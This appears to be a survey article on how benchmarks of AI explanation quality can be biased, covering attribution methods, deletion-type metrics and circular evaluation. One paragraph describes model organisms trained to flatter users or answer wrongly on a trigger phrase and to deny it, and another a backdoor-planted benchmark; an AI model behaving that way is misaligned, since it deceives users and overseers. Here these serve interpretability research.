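# Bias in benchmarks of explanation quality

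## How explanation methods work and how they are scored

An explanation method takes an AI model, and usually one input to it, and returns a statement of what drove the model's behaviour. For a model that sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable, the statement might be a list of the words that mattered most. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods, which often contradict each other. Sarpong and Commey (2026) report in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that a comparison of six methods on four tasks found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Researchers use benchmarks to choose among methods. A benchmark is a fixed set of models, data and metrics, and a metric is a formula that turns an explanation into a quality score. A benchmark is biased when something other than the accuracy of the explanations affects its scores.

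Benchmarks of explanation quality have no correct answers to compare explanations with. People can supply the correct labels for testing an image classifier, but they can't supply the model's true reasons. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, give the example of a skin cancer detector that works by spotting surgery markers on the skin. An explanation that exposed this would be very valuable because the developers did not know it beforehand, but for the same reason they would have had nothing to check the explanation against.

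Researchers score explanations by proxies, measurable quantities that they expect to be higher when an explanation is accurate. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) sorted the metrics in 362 publications into 41 groups. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that the proxies rest on different assumptions. Two proxies can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order.

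### Five ways to give each word a number

The most heavily studied explanations are feature attributions, which give each part of the input (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) a number for its importance to the output. Take a three-word review, "Funny and moving", and suppose that a model puts the probability that it is favourable at 0.90. Without "funny" the probability is 0.80. Without "moving" it is 0.70, and without either it is 0.50, a coin toss. The word "and" makes no difference in any combination. (The numbers are invented, but they are enough to work through most of what follows.)

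The **gradient** is the slope of the output, or how fast the probability would change if the input changed very slightly. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) motivated its use on image classifiers by starting from a linear model, where the size of each pixel's weight is that pixel's importance. A deep network is not linear, so they took the best linear approximation to it around the image, and the weights of that approximation are the gradient. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and the score for "moving" is the overall size of the slopes across its list.

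**Gradient times input** multiplies each input number by its slope, then adds up the products for each word to get that word's score. If the model is linear, the scores of all the words sum exactly to the difference between the model's output on the review and its output on an input of zeros. For other models, they generally do not.

**Occlusion** scores each word by how much the output changes when only that word is removed. Removing "funny" lowers the output from 0.90 to 0.80, so "funny" scores 0.10. "Moving" scores 0.20 and "and" scores zero.

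**LIME**, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), deletes random subsets of the words, runs the model on each shortened text, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to texts that are closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the word scores. On the example review, weighting all eight possible subsets equally would give "funny" a score of 0.15 and "moving" 0.25. If nearly all the weight goes to texts with at most one word missing, the scores approach those of occlusion.

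**SHAP.** Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrow the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Start with no words, add them one at a time, and note how much the output rises when each arrives; then average over every possible order. With $N$ for the set of words and $v(S)$ for the model's output when only the words in $S$ are present, the score of word $i$ is

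$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

"Funny" contributes 0.20 when it is added before "moving" and 0.10 when it is added after. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so the word's score is the average, 0.15. "Moving" gets 0.25 by the same calculation. The two scores sum to 0.40, the full difference between 0.50 and 0.90. Shapley values always sum to the total difference in this way.

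These methods measure importance in different ways and can give very different results for the same input. Sarpong and Commey work through a model with a single input $x$ and output $1-e^{-5x}$. Moving $x$ from 0 to 1 raises the output by about 0.993, nearly its full range, so a removal method would rate the input as decisive. But the curve is almost flat at $x=1$, with a slope of about 0.034, so a gradient method would rate the same input as nearly irrelevant. Both numbers are correct, but the first measures the total change in output between two points and the second measures the output's sensitivity to small changes at one point.

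### Fidelity and plausibility

Fidelity, or faithfulness, is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. Plausibility is how convincing people find it, or how well it agrees with what they expect. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that much research had failed to distinguish the two, and that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation is the model's actual reasoning.

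An explanation can have fidelity without plausibility. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. For one post, LIME attributed the prediction to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. The training data support this explanation, because "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. A reader choosing between explanations by how plausible they seemed would probably have preferred one that highlighted religious vocabulary.

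The reverse case is easy to build. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a system with an extra component, trained on justifications written by people, that writes a justification for each prediction. Given the review "Funny and moving", this component might well write that the reviewer laughed and felt touched. It could write the same sentence even if the classifier had relied on the length of the review.

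Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful to the model by reading it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They are also wary of measuring whether explanations help people do a task. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to trust the sensible-looking explanations and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights accurately describe how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any method to be perfectly faithful, since an explanation simplifies the model and so loses something. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, and on which inputs, than whether it is faithful at all.

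Benchmarks usually measure plausibility by comparing an explanation with human annotations. In the pointing game, which is used for images, an explanation scores a hit when its highest-scoring pixel falls inside a box that a person drew around the object. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, explain why a hit is weak evidence of fidelity. If a model recognises a car by the road beneath it, an explanation that correctly highlights the road counts as a miss.

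The best-known benchmark for text is *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), which combines seven datasets in which people had highlighted the evidence for each answer. One explanation tested on its film reviews was attention, the weights that a network computes when it combines the words of a text. Attention agreed better with the human highlights than LIME did, scoring 0.417 against 0.280 on a scale where 1 is perfect and random scores reach 0.259. But attention scored lower than LIME on comprehensiveness, a metric meant to capture fidelity, with 0.129 against 0.187.

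### Removing words and adding them back

Comprehensiveness belongs to a family of metrics that share one idea. If an explanation has correctly picked out the important features, then taking those features away should change the output a great deal, and keeping only those should preserve it. Let $x$ be an input with $L$ features and $f(x)$ the probability of the class that the model predicts on the full input. Rank the features from most to least important according to the explanation. Write $x_{-k}$ for the input without its top $k$ features and $x_{+k}$ for the input with only its top $k$. The four standard metrics are then

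$$\text{deletion}=\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}f(x_{-k})\qquad\text{insertion}=\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}f(x_{+k})$$

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\big[f(x)-f(x_{-k})\big]\qquad\text{sufficiency}=\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\big[f(x)-f(x_{+k})\big]$$

A good explanation scores low on deletion and sufficiency and high on insertion and comprehensiveness. The name "sufficiency" is confusing, because a low score means that the top features suffice. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced deletion and insertion for images. They defined each as the area under the curve that plots probability against the fraction of pixels removed or added, and the sums above are the step-by-step version. DeYoung and colleagues first define comprehensiveness and sufficiency for a single set of highlighted words, each as one subtraction. For methods that score every word, they average over the top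 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of the text. The formulas here, with one step per word, follow Zhou and Shah.

On the example review, occlusion and SHAP both rank "moving" first, "funny" second and "and" last. Removing the words in that order gives:

| Removed so far | Text left | Probability | Drop from 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | Funny and moving | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| "moving" | Funny and | 0.70 | 0.20 |
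| "moving", "funny" | and | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| all three | (empty) | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The drops sum to 1.00, and dividing by four gives a comprehensiveness of 0.25. The opposite ranking, which puts "and" first and "moving" last, would score 0.125. Occlusion and SHAP tie because the metric uses only the ranking, and they ranked the words in the same order despite giving them different numbers. The third column averages to 0.65, which is the deletion score and equals 0.90 minus 0.25. For a given model and input, deletion and comprehensiveness therefore measure the same thing in opposite directions, provided that both remove features in the same way.

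That proviso matters because most models cannot accept an input with parts missing, so the removed parts must be filled with a replacement value, usually called a baseline in the literature. For pixels, this can be black, grey, noise or a blur, and for words, a blank marker or a string of zeros. Zhou and Shah instead delete the word and close up the sentence. Petsiuk and colleagues fill removed pixels with a constant value when they compute deletion, but start from a heavily blurred image when they compute insertion. The same choice arises in explanation methods. Occlusion and LIME need a replacement value, and SHAP in its basic form averages over values the missing features could have taken. The choice of replacement can affect which method scores best.

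Whatever replaces the removed parts of an input, the result may be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the inputs the model learned from, and the model's output on it may mean little. An example is a review consisting only of the word "and". Petsiuk and colleagues note that if the first pixels to appear on a plain canvas happen to form an oval, the classifier may classify the image as a balloon with high confidence.

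### Newer objects of evaluation

Feature attribution treats the model as a function from inputs to outputs. Much recent work on language models studies their internal workings or tries to explain a whole model rather than one prediction, so there are new things to score.

**Sparse autoencoders.** At each word, a language model holds its working state as a list of numbers, often thousands of them, and people can seldom tell what any single number stands for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate small network that rewrites this list $a$ as a much longer list $z$, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds $a$ from $z$ as closely as it can. In the classic version, training minimises $\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$, where $\hat a$ is the rebuilt list and the second term penalises activity in $z$. Each entry of $z$ is called a feature (here something the SAE has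 learned, not a part of the input), and researchers hope each one stands for one recognisable thing. On "Funny and moving", one feature might be active for praise and another for talk of emotion. Researchers name a feature by looking at the passages where it is most active, or have a language model do so. They usually score an SAE by its rebuilding error for a given number of active features, and by how much the model's predictions worsen when $\hat a$ replaces $a$. They score a name by how well it predicts where its feature will be active in new text.

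**Model organisms.** In AI research, a model organism is a language model that researchers have trained to show a known behaviour, such as flattering its users or giving wrong answers whenever a certain phrase appears. The term comes from biology, where researchers study fruit flies because they can breed them with known traits. Researchers may also train the model to deny the behaviour. An investigator, either a person or another AI system, then receives the model and a set of tools without being told what is hidden. Because the researchers trained the behaviour into the model, they know the right answer and can score how often the investigator names it. Ideally, they compare this score with the same investigator's success rate without the tool being tested.

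**Explanations in words.** A second language model can write the explanation as ordinary text, working either from examples of what the model being explained does or directly from that model's internal activity. One common way to score the text is simulation, in which another model uses the explanation to predict what the explained model, or one feature inside it, will do on new inputs. The score is the accuracy of those predictions. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an earlier version in which people make the predictions. In other tests, a model tries to rebuild the original internal activity from the text alone or, where researchers have planted the behaviour, a judge compares the text with the known answer.

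## What it means for an explanation benchmark to be biased

Every metric described so far is a proxy, so part of a score can come from something other than the explanation's accuracy. **Favouring** is bias that raises one method above others for a reason other than its accuracy about the model. It misleads people choosing between methods. **Inflation** is bias that gives explanations high scores whether or not they contain anything true about the model. It misleads people deciding whether to rely on any of the methods.

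As an example of favouring, suppose a benchmark removes pixels by painting them grey, and the test image is a photograph of a grey elephant on green grass. The classifier gives "elephant" a probability of 0.90 (these numbers are also invented). Painting the elephant grey hardly changes the picture, so the probability falls only to 0.80. Painting the grass grey lowers it to 0.60, so an explanation that highlights the grass scores better on the deletion test. With black paint, the probability falls to 0.20 without the elephant and to 0.75 without the grass, so the explanation that highlights the elephant scores better. A method that itself uses grey for missing pixels would tend to overlook the elephant, and the grey benchmark would give it a better score for doing so.

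Inflation is easiest to see with a model that ignores its input and always outputs 0.50. Keeping only the highlighted words never changes its output, so even a random choice of words gets a sufficiency of zero, the best possible score. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) reports a similar result for language models that had not learned their task well. The attribution method with the strongest bias towards particular words or positions had a sufficiency of 0.00, as did other methods, so the metric did not reveal the bias. Comprehensiveness was also 0.00, a poor score on that metric, so a reader who checked both would have had some warning.

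It helps to write the score of a method $m$ as a sum:

$$S_m = F_m + c + d_m + \varepsilon_m$$

Here $F_m$ is the score the method should get for its accuracy, $c$ is a bonus that every explanation receives, $d_m$ is a bonus specific to this method, and $\varepsilon_m$ is random error. Inflation is a positive $c$, and favouring is a difference in $d_m$ between methods. Nobody can observe $F_m$, so the equation cannot be used to calculate the bias, but it does distinguish inflation from favouring. Inflation does not change the ranking unless scores cluster near the maximum, where real differences between methods disappear.

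### Noise, plausibility and deserved wins

The term $\varepsilon_m$ is random noise. It can make a benchmark with fifty images rank the wrong method first, but with five thousand images it mostly averages out. Bias does not average out, so when it causes a wrong ranking, adding images only makes that ranking look more certain.

A benchmark that measures plausibility is not biased if it presents its scores as plausibility, but the scores mislead people who read them as fidelity. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives an example with images of handwritten digits in which the brightness of the top left corner encodes the correct answer. A network trained on these images was over 99% accurate and relied heavily on that corner. An explanation that highlighted the corner was right about the network, but a simple edge detector, which traces the digit's outline without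 using the network, produced a more convincing picture. A benchmark that scored these two by human judgement and called the result fidelity would favour the edge detector.

Whether a metric is biased depends on why a method wins, and the ranking alone does not show that. A metric that ranks the same method first every time is not biased if that method is the most accurate. Several methods can also deserve high scores at once. On a linear model with zero as the replacement value, for example, occlusion, gradient times input and SHAP all give the same correct numbers.

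*Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2022) reports a case that is harder to judge. One of its metrics, Robustness-$S_r$, looks for the smallest change to the pixels an explanation marks as important that alters the model's decision, and a smaller change is a better score. On handwritten digits, a method called Greedy-AS came first with 0.061, ahead of the paper's own method, EVA, with 0.069. Greedy-AS also came last of nine methods on both deletion and insertion. Fel and colleagues attribute its win to an algorithm called PGD, which the metric uses to search for small changes and Greedy-AS uses to build its explanations. PGD can miss changes that exist, so the method and the metric can miss the same ones.

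EVA is not a neutral competitor either. Fel and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, it selects the pixels that minimise the theoretical version of this metric. This is not favouring by the definition above, because an explanation that finds the pixels to which the model is most sensitive is accurate about sensitivity. The shared search algorithm is different, because we learn little about how the model works from where PGD fails. If Greedy-AS kept its lead when the metric was computed with another search algorithm, the shared algorithm would be a poor explanation for that lead.

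### What the charge of bias rests on

*Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis on image models, says earlier work has shown that some "current and commonly used benchmarks are biased" and that explanation methods reflect these biases and end up giving wrong explanations. The 2022 paper on EVA contains nearly the same sentence. The thesis cites Sturmfels and colleagues (the article with the digit images), Hsieh and colleagues, and Hase and colleagues.

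A benchmark scoring explanations wrongly is a different problem from the explanations themselves being wrong, but using a fixed replacement value can cause both. In Fel's elephant example, masking a pixel that is already grey with grey has no effect, so its importance comes out too low. The same logic applies to any metric that uses a fixed replacement value, and to explanation methods that do so, such as occlusion. It does not show how often published rankings would change as a result.

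The three citations support a narrower claim than one about "commonly used benchmarks". Sturmfels and colleagues compared replacement values within one family of methods and found a hint that blurring does well when the test also blurs, but they did not run the other matching pairs or name a best choice. Elsewhere, Fel cites them for the weaker statement that a metric's replacement value "might favor" methods that share it, which fits their evidence better. Hsieh and colleagues object to fixed replacement values and propose robustness metrics instead, and Hase and colleagues address the unfamiliar inputs that removal creates. All three works concern feature attributions and what happens when a metric removes features. They give good reason to suspect deletion and similar metrics of bias, but they are not evidence about benchmarks for sparse autoencoders or written explanations, most of which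 came later.

Fel also ends an overview of these metrics by saying they allow a "fair and objective comparison" of methods. A later section of the same chapter uses deletion and insertion on 100 photographs of French railway signals to pick out the three most faithful methods, including one that the thesis introduces. Both the claim and this use of the metrics are consistent with the charge of bias only if the biases are small compared with the differences between methods, which would have to be measured.

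### Three criteria that reverse each other

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) argues instead that when metrics disagree, often none of them is wrong. It calls two criteria rank-non-equivalent if, for at least one model and input, they rank at least one pair of explanations in opposite order.

They prove this for three accepted criteria. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency appeared earlier, here in the version that uses a single set of top features. The other is infidelity, which treats the attribution scores as predictions. It changes the input slightly, uses the scores to predict how much the output should move, and averages the squared error:

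$$\text{infidelity}=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(\phi^{\top}I-[f(x)-f(x-I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $\phi$ is the list of attribution scores and $I$ is a random change to the input. Lower is better.

Their example has four features, each present or absent, and an output of 20 when all are present. (Dividing by 20 turns it into a probability.) Removing one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. But features 1 and 2 alone produce an output of only 1, while features 3 and 4 alone produce 6. Feature 1 matters a great deal when the others are there and hardly at all without features 3 and 4. The proof compares three explanations, taking the two highest-scored features of each as its selection:

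| Scores for features 1 to 4 | Top two | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

A different explanation scores best on each criterion. The explanation in the top row predicts the effect of every single-feature removal perfectly, so its infidelity is zero, yet its top two features are the worst pair to keep and the worst pair to remove. This disagreement does not come from noise or an unusual replacement value. The proof establishes that reversals are possible, but because the function was built for this purpose, we can't infer from it how common they are in real models.

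Shanklin and colleagues trace such reversals to three components that every criterion must specify. The comparisons are the other inputs the model runs on, such as the text without the highlighted words. The assessment is the response that counts in the explanation's favour, such as a large drop. The aggregation combines many assessments into one number, usually a mean and sometimes a correlation. They rewrite eight published criteria in this form and find that the deletion-type score that averages over many removal steps differs from comprehensiveness only in its comparisons.

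Shanklin and colleagues argue that people share a general idea of fidelity but have not agreed exactly what to measure, so their disagreement is neither a conflict between rival ideas of fidelity nor just measurement error. In their view, everyone agrees that an explanation should be accurate about the model's behaviour, but a list of scores can mean either that the prediction depends on the top features or that those features are enough to produce it. Fidelity is "incompletely specified" until someone chooses between these meanings, and the reasons for that choice have to come from the intended use of the explanation.

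Their worked example is credit. American lenders that refuse a loan must tell the applicant the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons with Shapley values, which divide the gap between the applicant's score and an approved reference applicant's score among the model's inputs. The law and its purposes give some guidance on who the reference should be. The notice is meant to explain why the application failed, so the reference should be close to the approval threshold. The researchers' illustration instead used a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile on every measure.

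The guidance does not settle how to treat interactions between factors. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4 but have no effect separately, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. The Shapley value assigns 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons names missed payments and recent applications. Yet correcting either of the first two factors would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either reason named. If the entry for credit use were a mistake, nothing in the notice would prompt the applicant to check it. Scoring each factor by the effect of correcting it alone does not solve the problem in general, because when either of two faults is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one changes nothing and both score zero.

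### When a choice becomes bias

If every odd setting counted as one more specification, one could use this argument to excuse any benchmark. Shanklin and colleagues do not go that far, and they leave open that some choices, including the replacement value, may be part of the claim in one context and a source of measurement error in another.

A workable criterion is whether the choice changes a question that somebody wants answered. Moving the reference applicant closer to the approval line changes the question from "why did this person score worse than an excellent applicant?" to "why was this person turned down?", and people want answers to both. Using grey paint rather than black on the elephant doesn't change any question that people want answered. If the ranking of methods depends on the paint colour, the benchmark favours some of them, whatever its designers intended.

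A benchmark can also be biased because it leaves a legitimate choice unreported. For example, one that measures comprehensiveness but reports it as "fidelity" will favour methods that look for features the prediction depends on over methods that look for features sufficient to produce it. Sarpong and Commey consider it usually ill-posed to ask which of two explanations is correct, and they offer a ten-item checklist of assumptions that studies should report. Reporting the choice removes this kind of bias, because readers can then see which claim the score is about. It helps less when a setting is arbitrary, since the setting still favours some methods after it is documented. If a setting matches the internal design of one competing method, it has to be justified by how the explanations will be used, or the match itself will decide the ranking.

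### Reliability tests from psychology

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) measured disagreement between metrics on a real network, using tools from psychometrics, the study of psychological tests. Psychometrics separates validity (a test measures what it should) from reliability (it gives consistent results). Researchers need the true explanations to check whether a fidelity metric is valid. But a valid metric must also be reliable, and they can check reliability without the true explanations.

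The experiment used one image classifier, trained on small photographs in ten classes, and all 10,000 test images. The explanation methods were the gradient, gradient times input, a version of SHAP, and deep Taylor decomposition, which passes relevance backwards through the network layer by layer. An edge detector served as a control. One metric was comprehensiveness over the first 100 pixels. Another removed the least important pixels first, so a small drop was good. A third correlated each pixel's score with the effect of changing that pixel alone. Each metric used two replacement values in separate runs, the average colour of the dataset and random colours.

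Krippendorff's alpha, $\alpha = 1 - D_o/D_e$, measures how consistently a metric ranks the methods from image to image, where $D_o$ is the disagreement observed between images and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings give 1 and random ones give 0, and researchers often treat anything under 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, for comprehensiveness with average colour. With random colours it was 0.22. These low values are a problem for anyone who wants to judge a single explanation. They are weaker evidence against the overall rankings, because the average scores over 10,000 images had very narrow margins of error, and different methods may really be best on different images.

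The metrics were also inconsistent with each other. For SHAP's explanations, the rank correlation between comprehensiveness and the single-pixel metric was 0.00. The correlation between comprehensiveness and the least-important-first metric ranged from 0.11 to 0.77, depending on the method that produced the explanations. Even versions of comprehensiveness that differed only in the replacement value had correlations between 0.57 and 0.77.

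The result most relevant to bias is that the edge detector scored best when the least important pixels were removed first. Gradient times input, one of the strongest methods under comprehensiveness, scored worst. Tomsett and colleagues point out that an edge detector gives low scores to large areas of flat colour, and that setting these areas to the average colour removes little that the classifier needs. In the terms of Shanklin and colleagues, the edge map amounts to a correct claim that these pixels can be removed without much effect. But the map would be the same for any classifier, including one that relied on the flat areas. A score that ranks it above methods that use the network therefore doesn't measure how well methods identify what the network relies on.

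Tomsett and colleagues say their numbers demonstrate that such metrics can be unreliable, but are not general facts about them. High reliability would not have shown that the metrics were unbiased, because a metric with the same bias on every image would be perfectly consistent. Including the edge detector, which comprehensiveness regularly ranked low, raised alpha from 0.37 to the 0.48 above. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024), which reused two of these tests, repeats the point that reliability is necessary for validity but does not guarantee it.

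### Tests that can reveal bias

Detecting a consistent bias requires an intervention, and the easiest is to vary a setting that should not matter and check whether the ranking changes. When Tomsett and colleagues switched from average to random colours, the top method under comprehensiveness changed from gradient times input to SHAP. Such a change shows that the benchmark favours some methods, provided that the setting really is arbitrary, which is best decided before seeing the results. If the ranking stays the same, this rules out bias only from the settings tried.

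A random control can test for inflation. The evaluator shuffles the explanation, or replaces the trained model with one whose weights are random, and scores the result. If the score stays high, it did not depend on the explanation being true. The control needs care because the same explanation can occasionally be correct for both a random model and a trained one. The 2020 article by Sturmfels and colleagues constructs such a case, using digit images in which the strength of scattered noise encodes the answer.

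A related test compares a method meant to read a model's internals with a competitor that sees only the inputs, or the inputs and outputs, and produces explanations in the same format. The edge detector is an extreme example because it sees only the inputs. For written explanations, the competitor can be a language model that reads the same text as the model being explained and guesses the explanation. If the competitor scores as well as the method under test, the explanations may still be true, since some behaviour is easy to guess from outside, but the score is no longer evidence that the method found something inside the model.

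The most direct test is to compare explanations with a known answer, which requires building a model whose reasons are known. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) does this by planting a backdoor, a pattern that the model has learned to respond to in a fixed way, so a good attribution should highlight the pattern. This can expose favouring and inflation together, but evaluators must still make other choices, such as which of the model's outputs to explain and how to process the scores afterwards. Success on a constructed model also may not carry over to ordinary ones. In early experiments, Tomsett and colleagues generated images from simple rules to have true maps to compare against. They could obtain such maps only for very simple models, and the results did not match what they found on more complex models and data.

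## Metrics built on the same definition of importance as the method

Evaluation is circular when a metric computes nearly the same quantity as one of the methods it is used to evaluate. In the extreme case, the two share a formula, and the best-scoring method is predictable without an experiment. More often they share one ingredient, such as the way they remove a word, and measuring how much that affects the scores requires an experiment.

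### A perfect score by construction

Zhou and Shah prove the simplest case. Deletion rank correlation is a metric that removes each word on its own, records how far the output drops, and computes the rank correlation between those drops and the explanation's scores. Occlusion defines a word's importance as exactly this drop. Write $\delta_i$ for the drop when only word $i$ is missing and $e_i$ for the explanation's score. Occlusion sets $e_i=\delta_i$, so

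$$\rho(\delta,e)=\rho(\delta,\delta)=1$$

for every model, and for every input on which the drops are not all equal. In Zhou and Shah's experiment on a film-review classifier, occlusion scored 1.000, LIME 0.527, SHAP 0.369 and the gradient 0.162. Occlusion would also have scored 1.000 on a classifier with random weights.

The perfect score is correct in that occlusion does report the effect of removing each word alone, but the metric can't be used to decide whether that effect is a good definition of importance. Zhou and Shah use the example "This movie is great, superb and beautiful" against a related metric, which checks whether removing the top word changes the model's decision, but the example also works here. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model's output starts at 0.50, rises by 0.48 if at least one of the three adjectives is present, and rises by 0.01 if "movie" is present.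 Removing any one adjective changes nothing because the other two remain. Occlusion therefore gives all three adjectives a score of zero and ranks "movie" as the most important word, with a deletion rank correlation of 1. SHAP gives each adjective 0.16 and "movie" 0.01, which explains the high output far better, but its deletion rank correlation is 0, no better than guessing.

Other metrics have the same problem. Sarpong and Commey describe one that checks whether the scores add up to the total change in output. SHAP guarantees this, so it passes trivially. On "Funny and moving", occlusion's scores add up to 0.30 rather than 0.40, and the metric would penalise it for lacking a property it wasn't designed to have. Infidelity depends on how the evaluator chooses to change the input. If the evaluator removes single features, occlusion gets a perfect score of zero. In the four-feature example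 from Shanklin and colleagues, the explanation with zero infidelity was occlusion's.

### Deletion tests and leave-one-out

Most benchmarks use metrics that remove several words, so the overlap with any one method is only partial. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of this overlap for a variant of occlusion called input marginalisation. This method uses BERT, a language model trained to fill in blanks, to replace a word with likely alternatives rather than leave a gap, then runs the classifier on each version and averages the outputs. Kim and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2020, had reported that it beat simpler versions of occlusion on a metric that also filled the gaps with BERT's suggestions.

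Pham and colleagues added a competitor that Kim and colleagues had left out, plain leave-one-out, which deletes the word and closes up the sentence. They then scored both methods with both versions of the deletion metric (low is good):

| Data | How the metric removes words | Input marginalisation | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | deletes them | 0.473 | **0.424** |
| Film reviews | replaces them using BERT | **0.492** | 0.507 |
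| Sentence pairs | deletes them | 0.391 | **0.251** |
| Sentence pairs | replaces them using BERT | **0.282** | 0.333 |

Each method does better when the metric removes words the same way the method does. To decide between the methods, Pham and colleagues deleted or replaced each one's top-ranked words throughout the data, retrained the classifier and measured its accuracy, which should fall further if the words mattered more. Leave-one-out did significantly better in one comparison, where accuracy was 74.6%, against 76.2% for the other method. The remaining comparisons showed no significant difference. Leave-one-out also agreed more closely with human highlights.

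Pham and colleagues also found a defect in input marginalisation that the matching metric is poorly suited to detect. In "hot air balloons", BERT gives "hot" a probability close to 1 as the first word, so marginalising over BERT's predictions barely changes the classifier's output and "hot" scores near zero. The score stayed near zero even after they randomised the classifier's weights. A metric that replaces "hot" with BERT's top prediction leaves the text unchanged, so it also measures no change in the output.

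Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, argue that every deletion metric is itself an attribution method, because it assigns an importance to a set of words. When the set contains one word, the metric is the same as leave-one-out. A comparison based on such a metric would then measure how similar two attribution methods are rather than how faithful either is. To demonstrate this, they tested three methods on one sentiment classifier and made each come first by changing the metric. Leave-one-out won when the metric deleted words (0.526, against 0.588 for input marginalisation; lower is better). Input marginalisation won when BERT replaced the words instead (0.617 against 0.666). The third method, HEDGE, scores a phrase by blanking out the rest of the sentence. It came last on both of those metrics but won when the metric blanked out the unimportant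 words (0.984 against 0.896; higher is better).

HEDGE's win is the weaker evidence of bias because blanking out the unimportant words tests sufficiency rather than comprehensiveness, which is a different but legitimate thing to measure. The reversal between the other two methods is more troubling because only what replaced the removed words changed. Ju and colleagues conclude that nobody should use such metrics for quantitative comparisons.

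Pham and colleagues say the bias exists "in principle" in comprehensiveness too, but in Zhou and Shah's experiment occlusion scored only 0.509 on that metric, behind LIME at 0.682 and SHAP at 0.612, even though the metric and occlusion both delete words. A likely reason is that Zhou and Shah removed words until none were left, while the other two studies stopped at 20%. LIME and SHAP run the model on texts with many words missing, which is closer to a full deletion curve than removing one word is. If so, the bias is still present but favors LIME instead. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) reports that the designers of the M4 benchmark acknowledged a similarity of method involving LIME that may have skewed their evaluation.

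### Searching for the best score

Zhou and Shah draw a different lesson from these overlaps. They ask why, if comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure the quality of an explanation, one shouldn't search for the explanation with the best score. They say that an explanation solves a metric on a given input if no other explanation scores higher on that input. Their target is comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, so that a higher score is better.

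The target depends only on how the explanation ranks the words, so one could in theory try every ranking. But the sentences in the data average 19 words, and 19 words can be ranked in more than $10^{17}$ ways. Beam search avoids trying them all by building the ranking from the top and keeping only the most promising partial rankings. This works because the target is a sum of terms, each of which depends only on the words ranked so far.

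On "Funny and moving", the search first tries each word in first place. Removing "moving" lowers the output by 0.20, and keeping only "moving" leaves it 0.10 short of the original, so the word contributes 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10. "Funny" contributes 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.10 and "and" contributes 0 − 0.40 = −0.40. With "moving" in first place, "funny" adds 0.40 as the second word and "and" would add only 0.10, so the search ends with "moving", "funny", "and". Zhou and Shah kept the 100 best beginnings at each step and got these results:

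| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | **0.720** |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.481 |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 |
| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.218 |
| Random scores | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |

Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from an input of zeros to the actual input, then multiplies the result by the input. When the search kept only a single beginning, it scored 0.697 and took 0.38 seconds per text, compared with 4.75 seconds for LIME.

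Zhou and Shah call the wider idea the definition-evaluation duality. Any metric defines a method, namely searching for the best score. Conversely, any method $d$ defines a metric that ranks it first:

$$m(x,e)=-\lVert e-d(x)\rVert$$

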